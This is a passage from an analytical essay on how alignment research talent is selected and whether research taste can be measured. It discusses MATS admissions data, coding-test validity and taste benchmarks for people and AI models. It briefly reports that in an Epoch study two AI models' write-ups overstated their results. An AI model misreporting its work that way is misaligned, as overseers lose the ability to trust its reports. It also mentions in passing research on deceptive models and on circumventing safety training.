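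That is a large concession, because interpretability employs many people who are good at running experiments. It suggests that Wentworth objects to particular lines of work more than to experimental skill. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since researchers should favour problems they can solve. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows.

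### Would Terence Tao be good at alignment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, argued in a 2022 essay that paying famous geniuses millions of dollars each wouldn't produce great alignment work. He reasoned that we can recognise them as geniuses because their fields quickly show which results are good, and that they might do much worse without that feedback. He accepted that talented people in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading were a better bet than random people, but he was more hopeful about promising to pay large sums for good work once it was done.

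Terence Tao is a useful example because his contest record and research ability are undisputed, leaving only the question of whether his judgement would carry over to alignment. In an online discussion, a sceptic thought people overestimate how closely mathematical ability is related to alignment ability. The sceptic suggested that Tao might lack a strong interest in philosophical and big-picture questions, which the sceptic considered necessary for getting them right. Tao might also be poor at recognising an insight in alignment early on, or too settled in his views after a career in pure mathematics.

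The sceptic also suggested that political forecasting is closer to alignment than mathematics is, because mathematicians explore a known domain. The other participant replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for inventing new domains, whereas forecasters mostly combine existing data and opinions. This is a good reply, and the sceptic conceded that mathematical genius might be quite highly correlated with being a great alignment researcher. The remaining doubt was whether someone could use that potential after decades of pure mathematics.

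They still disagreed about whether alignment researchers could judge Tao's early ideas. The sceptic thought they could after a trial, as English professors could judge his writing. The other participant found it laughable that such a young field might turn Tao away. English professors can compare his work with centuries of good writing, but alignment researchers have no solved version of their problem and disagree about what progress looks like. A trial might therefore mainly show whether Tao's taste matched that of his assessors.

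Even the sceptic was willing to offer great mathematicians a lot of money for a trial project. The difficulty was the time experienced researchers would have to spend advising them and assessing the results.

### More good ideas than people to carry them out

In November 2025 Simon Lermen, who had been a fellow in two MATS cohorts, argued that MATS should test whether applicants understand why AI might be dangerous. For example, MATS could ask them to explain, without the internet or a chatbot, why training might lead an AI to seek power. Lermen thought someone with no technical skill but a deep understanding of the problem was more valuable than a skilled person with no understanding of it.

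A commenter disagreed, saying that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can execute. The commenter added that good alignment research had become technically harder because keeping up with advances in AI required complicated training setups. They thought people without technical skill would be armchair theorists, and that someone could build excellent research tools without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

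Others replied that the surplus of ideas wasn't new, since one senior researcher had published a list of project ideas more than three years earlier. If the surplus existed then, it can't explain why the field's needs have changed. Someone also still has to choose between the ideas. One person recalled that a third to a half of the projects in one MATS cohort were in interpretability, and had worried that strong engineers were joining that field without being able to judge how useful it was.

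Someone else asked what "good idea" meant, since the field seemed to lack ideas likely to solve alignment. The first commenter meant ideas with one of the best available combinations of tractability and usefulness. They didn't expect an outright solution, but thought many small advances in parallel might get close enough. By that definition, a field can have plenty of good ideas even if none would solve its central problem, so the two commenters could agree about every project and still disagree about whether the field was short of ideas.

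Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, also takes the second view. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), he lists research programmes he thinks could make good use of more people, including interpretability and AI governance. If ideas turn out to be scarce, he would fund many unusual ones in the hope that a few succeed, and offer prizes for new ones. This is a reasonable answer to those who would keep the field small because ideas are scarce, provided newcomers bring ideas of their own. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his organisation trains those newcomers.

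Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was alarmed when Kidd wrote that standards at MATS had risen with every cohort. Habryka thought the typical fellow had become steadily worse, and that half the fellows couldn't explain by the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd denied this. Lermen thought it was "somewhat true", though most of the fellows he met were very concerned about the danger.

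Kidd's evidence was that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores all improved. Habryka replied that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if the fellowship was attracting more people who were good at looking suitable. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine learning skill.

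Kidd agreed that this was basically correct but saw it as a good thing, so they disagree mainly about what MATS should select for. The fellowship's own data can't easily settle this because, as *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* points out, MATS can't observe quality directly and has measured it differently in different cohorts.

### The average fellow and the outstanding one

Another commenter under Lermen's post suggested how Kidd and Habryka could both be right. Early fellows were chosen more for their interest in a field that was then obscure, and recent ones more for coding. The early fellows may have been slightly worse on average but more varied in ability, so that their cohorts produced more of the very best researchers. If a few outstanding people account for most of the field's progress, the early cohorts may have achieved more in total.

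Suppose each fellow's score measures how much useful research they go on to do. Fellows chosen for coding average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and those chosen for interest average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. The table shows how many out of 1,000 fellows in each group would exceed various scores if both groups' scores followed a bell curve.

| Score | Chosen for coding | Chosen for interest |
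|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | 159 | 91 |
| Above 80 | 23 | 23 |
| Above 90 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Choosing for interest finds fewer good researchers but nearly three times as many outstanding ones. It lowers the total score by 10,000 points, or 10 per fellow, and finds 2.5 more people above 90. To make up for the lost points, each of those people would have to contribute about 4,000 points beyond their score, as much as 67 average fellows chosen for coding. Choosing for interest is therefore well worth it if the best researchers are over a thousand times as good as the average one, as a participant in the Tao discussion thought possible, but not if they are ten times as good.

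The argument depends entirely on the difference in spread. If the standard deviation were also 15 among the fellows chosen for coding, 23 of them would score above 90, six times as many as in the other group. A test doesn't narrow the spread much by itself. Admitting the top 10% on a test with a validity of 0.40 raises average performance but reduces the spread of performance by only 7%, so a programme that did this would admit a larger number of outstanding people than one that chose at random.

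Selecting on coding would therefore lose outstanding researchers only if it displaced a better criterion for finding them. Strong interest in an obscure field is plausibly a better criterion, but nobody in the discussion had data on it. The commenter described the idea as about 80% armchair reasoning.

Lermen's memories fit this quite well. A few people in the earlier of his two cohorts impressed him more than almost anyone in the later one, but the earlier cohort also had more very weak fellows. This is one person's impression of two cohorts, and outstanding people are so rare that luck matters a great deal. In the example, a cohort of 120 would have about a 37% chance of including someone above 90 if MATS selected for interest, and about a 15% chance if it selected for coding.

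### What employers say they need

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to spend still turn promising people away. These organisations prefer to hire someone who can choose a direction and work independently from the start.

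This makes research taste valuable even to an organisation with plenty of ideas, because a junior with good judgement needs less of a senior researcher's time. MATS Research calls taste perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive. Some employers also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work well without close supervision. If so, a mentor's high rating at the end of a fellowship is weak evidence of taste.

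The three types of researcher used in the interviews come from *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which drew on 31 earlier interviews. Connectors create new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage projects and help other people do research. In 2024 the large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. In late 2025 technical organisations still preferred Iterators, which supports the view that execution is scarce.

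But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers benefited much more because they noticed when AI-written code was poorly designed, while juniors often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers therefore expected less demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks, and more for people with taste and strategic judgement. A timed coding test mostly measures work that these employers expected to hand over to AI.

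These forecasts depend on the judgement of the people who made them. MATS Research chose the organisations and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS had not specifically checked, though they seemed to point in the right direction. Employers also hire mainly for research they have already decided to do, so they would notice a shortage of Iterators even if Wentworth were right that most of that research is aimed at the wrong problems.

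### What would settle the dispute?

AI provides a natural experiment because it makes execution easier. If execution was the main constraint, teams with a backlog of good ideas should now make much faster progress on the problems that matter. If ideas were the constraint, those teams will publish more but make little more progress on the hard problems than before. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes a related assumption, that alignment research is limited by capability and will therefore speed up as AI improves. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

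Both sides expect more papers, so counting them won't show which side is right. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as progress, or on who should judge it. When Habryka and Kidd disagreed about the value of new AI safety organisations, Habryka similarly proposed a bet, with a small panel of trusted outsiders to judge it after five years.

A quicker test would be to collect the ideas that senior researchers say they have no time for, and ask Wentworth and other critics which would matter if they worked. Wentworth already judges results by whether they would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed. If the critics approved of many of the ideas, execution would be scarce even by their standards, and fellowships would have good reason to select for it. If they approved of almost none, hiring more people to work through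 the backlog would do little to meet their objection. The two sides would then have to argue about whether small advances can add up to a solution, and they couldn't settle that by counting unfinished projects.

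## Can research taste be measured?

Research taste can be partly measured. If the problem is fixed, researchers can score how well someone designs experiments, because the results arrive within days. Scoring someone's choice of problem is much harder. The usual methods compare the choice with experienced researchers' opinions or with citation counts, and neither is good evidence that the choice was right. Until someone finds a better method, nobody can show that olympiads, coding tests or even the taste test MATS gave applicants in 2026 find people who choose good problems.

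### How much do experienced researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) from safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to those questions. The result was 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

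Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four judges per question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement with people outside the pair was 49%. Agreement was higher only when researchers were strongly confident, at 59% before discussion and 68% after, and these judgements made up less than a fifth of the later comparisons. Baig and colleagues recommend the discussion stage, but the 59% and 68% figures both come from fewer than 80 comparisons, so chance could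 easily explain the nine-point rise.

The benchmark uses only the clearest cases. To include a pair of proposals, Baig and colleagues required that one researcher be strongly confident about both after discussion and score them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

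*TASTE* estimated human accuracy by comparing these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two matched 77% of the time. Its online summary gives a higher figure, 83%, for the 50 pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

### What does 77% mean?

The 77% is for pairs that at least one expert found easy to tell apart. When Baig and colleagues included every comparison, agreement was close to chance.

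Agreement also differs from accuracy. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 0.77 then implies that p is about 0.87, and a rate of 0.53 implies that p is about 0.62. So researchers who agree only slightly more often than chance could still be judging noticeably better than chance. If the benchmark's answers are right 87% of the time, someone with perfect taste would score only 87% on it.

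But researchers can also agree because they share a mistake, such as having all learned to like a technique that doesn't work. All ten came from MATS or Constellation, an AI safety research centre, so they may well have shared some opinions.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases the researchers expected different results, for example because one thought a technique would generalise better. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 17% someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. More time would prevent many of the misreadings, and running the experiments would show whose expectations were right. Neither would settle how to weigh importance against tractability, which is a large part of what Wentworth and his critics disagree about.

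A fellowship that scored applicants by their agreement with its mentors would therefore partly measure whether they shared the mentors' priorities. That could help match fellows with mentors, but it would penalize applicants who had noticed something the mentors had missed.

### AI models on the same benchmark

The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, gave the right answer on 60% of the 92 pairs. A single model that guessed would typically score within about 5 percentage points of 50%, but the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach 60% roughly four times in ten. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had longer to reason, which is some evidence of real skill. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

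Some of the errors have a clear cause. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 right of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. Applicants who are anxious to give examiners what they asked for might do the same.

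Comparing 60% with 77% is also a little unfair to the models, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals. When a reader pointed this out, a team member agreed that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

### Citations as a measure of taste

We could rely less on opinions if later events showed which projects had been worth doing. In *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two collaborators tried using citations for this. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how fast they gathered citations over 15 months. The papers were all about improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by reward). AI models then read a description of each paper's idea, without its results, and chose between the ideas two at a time. A model with good taste should have produced a ranking similar to the one based on citations.

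None of the leading models of late 2025 did well, even when told to predict citations and ignore everything else. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often reveal how well the idea worked.

Mahajan and colleagues doubt their measure because citations may reflect how famous a paper's authors are or how much computing power they had. Every paper in the sample had been published, so its experiments had presumably succeeded, and the test couldn't show whether a model can predict when an idea will fail. No people took the test, so a model's low score might mean only that citations are hard to predict.

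*TastyBench* also includes only papers with at least 20 citations, and this restricted range probably makes any real skill look weaker than it is. Citations are an especially poor measure of taste in alignment research if Wentworth is right that the field rewards work on easy problems, because the most popular papers would be the ones he considers least useful.

### Can experts predict which ideas will work?

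In one direct test, experts could not reliably predict which of two research ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) showed experts in natural language processing pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on standard benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9% of the time. A language model that Wen's team had trained on thousands of earlier comparisons was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions.

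This 49% is better compared with the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues found before any filtering, and both are about what guessing would produce. The 77% is for pairs that someone found easy, while Wen's experts had to answer whether or not they felt confident, so the gap between 49% and 77% doesn't show that experts agree far more than they should.

Experts can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered AI-written research ideas more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an AI or a human expert. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

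In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 kinds of incentive would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the truth and beat 96% of the individual ones. But academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the rest. If alignment is similar, a fellowship should average several reviewers' ratings and shouldn't assume the most senior reviewer is the best judge.

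Nobody has measured agreement and accuracy on the same set of alignment proposals. Doing so with the *TASTE* benchmark would mean carrying out its 50 proposals. Each human-written original was meant to take one or two researchers four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If all 50 were that size, they would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and cost up to $3 million in computing. People would still have to judge which results mattered.

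### Scoring decisions by their results

Taste is much easier to measure on problems where a computer can score the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system writes and runs the code, so someone with good ideas doesn't lose marks for slow coding. The test-taker then reads the results and plans the next experiment.

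Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compare test-takers by how much of that time they need. If an expert takes 20 hours to reach some score and a model takes 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard with a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. So the best AI system probably designs experiments more efficiently than good specialists do, at least on tasks of this kind.

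For recruitment, it matters more that people can take this test. The tasks have no known best answer, and a good score depends on a long series of decisions about what to try. But a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly for about 75 hours of the expert's time, so testing all 2,200 applicants to a MATS round would cost about $20 million. The experts also worked on tasks in their own specialities, so the results don't show whether someone who did well on one task would do well on another.

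Jaffe and Sherburn noticed some habits that distinguished the best people from the models. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. People usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and seldom dropped an idea halfway through.

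Real research usually lacks such a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and no experts tried the harder version. But we'd expect such a drop if deciding how to measure progress is a large part of the work.

Other tests look at single decisions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives AI models a partly finished task and two possible next steps, then checks which step led to a better outcome. It also checks for questions that a judge could answer without knowing anything about the task. A person could answer dozens of such questions in an afternoon, so this format might suit admissions better than a 75-hour project.

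In *rTaste* (2026), an AI agent proposes five inexpensive experiments and ranks them, and a separate system attempts all five. This is a good design because researchers normally never learn what their rejected ideas would have shown. The agents' first choices were the most valuable more often than random picks would have been. However, three language models judged the value of the results, so the test still depends on opinion.

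Skill at designing experiments may not carry over to choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TastyBench* lists how these two kinds of taste are related as an open question.

### AI systems as contest winners

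AI systems are now good enough at well-posed problems to be an interesting test case. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist, who says the proof's construction is completely new.

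Their research judgement looks much weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

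In October 2026, Epoch reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

An experiment on alignment itself had the opposite result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on whatever raised the score. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to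 eight hours each on methods for seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea.

The human ideas did too badly for luck alone to explain the result. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both reduced the fault and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

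But the agents had far more attempts. The researchers submitted about four ideas per fault and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. If the quality of ideas followed the same bell curve for people and agents, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. So the agents could have won easily without having better ideas on average. Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score is also partly due to luck, though the methods reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

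Epoch's October comparison may have had the opposite problem. Two AI models had to match a training method developed by people, and such a method usually attracts attention because it worked better than many others that people tried. In both experiments, the side that had made more attempts won.

The results are consistent if we separate tasks by how quickly the researcher finds out whether a decision was right. AI systems do very well when a proof checker or benchmark can mark their attempts, even on previously unsolved problems. They do much worse when they must decide which finding matters or which proposal is worth four months of work. Chen and colleagues chose the faults and the benchmarks before the agents began, which removed much of the need for taste. Much alignment work has no such benchmark, as the difficulty of testing deception detectors shows.

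Lack of originality explains the pattern less well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model examine 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either. Combining known methods was probably sensible with 40 hours on one chip.

### Why AI systems are weak evidence about people

AI systems can be excellent at contests without having comparable research taste, so the two are different skills, which few people doubted. But a recruiter needs to know whether people who do better in contests also tend to have better taste. That could be true even if medallists' taste is unremarkable compared with their mathematics.

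Among AI models, contest ability and some kinds of taste rise together. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' scores on designing experiments closely followed an index of their general capability. This isn't strong evidence for using contests, because later models are better at almost everything. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

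The skills may also have become less correlated in AI systems because of how companies train these systems. A company can give a model enormous numbers of problems that a program can grade, but it has no such supply of research decisions with known results. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators expected models to improve greatly by default at research with measurable results, but was unsure how far this would carry over to research without measurable results.

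An olympiad contestant trains on a few thousand problems at most, and has to rely much more than a language model does on general reasoning, curiosity and persistence, which are also useful in research. Among Sternberg's students, scores on short reasoning tests had small positive correlations with scores on research tasks, and IMO scores predict later work in mathematics. A language model's weak judgement doesn't invalidate this evidence about people. People also can't make up for poor taste by trying 150 methods in two days, so a person who succeeds in research probably needed better taste than a model with the same results.

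A direct test on people is affordable. Researchers could give 100 newcomers to the field a timed coding test and one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. This would cost about $900,000 if each attempt cost as much as the experts' did. Chance would typically move the correlation between the two scores by about 0.1, so researchers could distinguish a strong relationship from none. The study still wouldn't measure how well the newcomers choose problems. That would require letting them pick their own projects and waiting several years for the results.

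## Did a coding test predict performance in an alignment fellowship?

In three successive cohorts of MATS fellows, scores on the CodeSignal coding test had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. But MATS had used those scores to help choose the fellows, and that kind of selection can hide a modest benefit, so the results don't show that the test was useless. They do suggest that MATS relied on it too heavily.

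The figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 with no named author. It uses MATS's application records and mentors' ratings, so it almost certainly comes from inside the organisation. One analysis, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits someone called Sanyu with reprocessing old applications. Sanyu Rajakumar runs the fellowship's application process, according to his page on MATS's website, *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The method notes to another analysis, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI probably did some of the work.

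### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

For its summer 2026 round, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. Previously, each stream (a mentor or small group of mentors with their own line of research) reviewed its own applicants. There were 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* At stage 1, they described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model removed those who were clearly unsuitable, leaving 1,991.

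At stage 2, a language model graded each application on a set of criteria and combined the grades into a composite score. For the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up half of the composite, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Most of the technical part was machine learning and software engineering, and mathematics counted for only 7% of the total.

The 804 people who reached stage 3 applied to particular streams, which could set their own interviews and tests. Each stream then ranked the applicants it wanted. The streams ranked 189 people in total, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

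The composite shows how selection makes a measure less predictive. Its AUC for predicting which applicants the streams would rank was 0.82 across the whole empirical track, but MATS found it was only 0.68 among those who reached stage 3. Most people with low composites were gone by then, and those who remained were harder to tell apart.

CodeSignal scores weren't part of the 2026 composite, but they counted at stage 2 in the three previous cohorts. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to check more applicants' software engineering ability before admitting them.

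### What the coding scores predicted

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares coding scores with admission and mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, which all took the same test. The mentors' ratings are averaged across domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Rated fellows with a score | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
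|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Coding scores probably predicted admission in part because reviewers looked at them. The analysis also gave a score of zero to anyone MATS had caught cheating. So the AUCs show that coding scores were related to admission, but they aren't evidence that reviewers should have given the scores any weight.

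MATS calls the contrast between the two outcomes a paradox and considers it a robust finding. The average of the three correlations, weighted toward larger cohorts, is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.05. This rules out a strong positive relationship among the fellows, but zero is well within the interval, so it doesn't establish a negative relationship.

These figures also leave out more than a quarter of the fellows. Mentors rated 275 people in the three cohorts, but MATS could match coding scores to ratings for only 198. The others may have joined streams that didn't need programmers.

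### What the test could have predicted among all applicants

MATS considered much more than coding when it chose fellows, so range restriction (the fellows all being strong programmers) explains very little of the test's poor result. Given that about one applicant in nine got in, the AUCs imply a correlation of only about 0.45 between coding scores and MATS's overall judgement of applicants. Selection on that judgement would reduce the standard deviation of coding scores by about 9%.

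Collider bias is a bigger problem, because weak programmers presumably needed other strengths to get in.

The separate ratings fit this explanation quite well. When the three cohorts were pooled, coding scores correlated at −0.25 with commitment to the mission and −0.15 with knowledge of AI safety, but only −0.07 with research execution and −0.03 with domain skill. MATS describes all these correlations as small and inconsistent. But the correlation with commitment was negative in every cohort, and its pooled interval runs from −0.38 to −0.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

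Strong programmers in general may also be less committed to AI safety, which would support Habryka's worry about whom the fellowship was attracting. Ratings of the fellows alone can't separate the two explanations.

To estimate the test's validity among all applicants, we also need to know how well MATS's overall judgement predicted ratings. That is unknown because nobody rated the applicants MATS rejected, so the table shows what the pooled correlation implies under different assumptions about it. We use the same correction for combined selection as in the earlier example of a contest plus a second signal, and we assume that scores and ratings roughly follow bell curves.

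| Assumed validity of MATS's overall judgement | Best estimate of the coding test's validity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The two middle rows are the most plausible. In cohorts 8 and 9, human reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. MATS found that the four scores together accounted for 16% and 18% of the variation in fellows' ratings. Fitting four scores to so few people exaggerates how well they predict ratings, and a standard correction reduces both figures to about 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. The correlation would probably be somewhat higher among all applicants.

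On these assumptions, the coding test's validity was probably between about −0.1 and 0.2. It could match the 0.28 validity of IMO scores for predicting mathematical output only if MATS's overall judgement had a validity of at least 0.65, which would be remarkably high for any admissions process.

The calculation also suggests that MATS gave the test too much weight. If MATS had combined its evidence optimally and reached an overall validity of 0.5, the coding test's own validity would be 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.23. That is at the top of the interval in the table, and the best estimate is half as large.

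### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors gave each fellow four ratings, and fellows rated highly on one tended to be rated highly on the others. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the ratings that captures the most variation. That combination captured 60% to 69% of the variation in each of four cohorts, so the correlations between pairs of ratings must have averaged about 0.5 to 0.6, though some pairs were more strongly correlated than others.

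MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow rates them highly on everything. But some fellows may be good at everything, which would produce the same ratings. A single overall impression also doesn't fully explain the ratings, because coding scores correlated very differently with commitment and with domain skill.

There were almost as many mentors as fellows, so the ratings have no common standard. One mentor's 7 may be another's 8. This adds noise, which lowers every correlation with the ratings, including that of the coding test.

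It is much less clear whether the ratings capture research taste. Fellows also write a research plan, which reviewers grade. Writing a plan is closer to choosing a problem than taking a coding test is. Yet MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between plan scores and mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, or about 0.13 when pooled. Plan scores also had almost no relationship with later publications.

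Either the plan scores are mostly noise or mentors reward something other than a good plan. Both are quite possible, since experienced researchers agreed so little about proposals in the *TASTE* experiment. A test that predicted mentors' ratings perfectly might therefore still be bad at finding people who choose good problems.

### What else in an application helps?

No single application feature strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fitted a model to the available features in each cohort, including coding scores, education and experience. The models accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings.

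These figures are also too high, because a model with many features will fit some of the noise in a small group. The model used about five features for the 57 fellows in Cohort 7, and about nine for the 67 and 55 fellows in the later cohorts. The standard correction reduces the figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. So the features MATS recorded leave out most of what made mentors consider a fellow successful. MATS thinks the project and the match with the mentor matter a lot.

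Publication record is the signal MATS is keenest to keep. In cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for it contributed more than any other feature to predicting who would publish after the fellowship. This makes sense, since people who have written papers know how to write another. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, but MATS measured them on the same fellows it had used to fit the models, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

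In cohort 9, for example, only 13 of 87 fellows had published anything. The real features produced an AUC of 0.75, about what nine columns of random numbers would typically produce when fitted to a group like that.

References were no more informative. In cohort 9, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged a rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that whether someone had an AI safety referee did not improve predictions based on the four review scores.

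### The research-taste exercise

In summer 2026, some empirical streams asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who did.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
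| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The exercise had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting which applicants the streams would rank, about the same as the composite's among the same people. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so the exercise measured something the composite missed. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

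We'd expect a good test of taste to have a low correlation with the composite, which mostly reflects experience and technical skill, but we'd expect the same of a noisy test. Pure noise wouldn't predict rankings unless the streams trusted the scores. They may have, since they had asked for the exercise and presumably saw the results. However, MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves of the exercise, so the scores do reflect something consistent about people's answers.

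MATS has not compared scores on the exercise with anyone's performance in the fellowship. In May it had no ratings for the summer 2026 fellows, because the programme ran from June to August. It could make the comparison now, although perhaps only 75 of the people who took the exercise got places. With so few people, chance would typically move the correlation by about 0.12, so MATS could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

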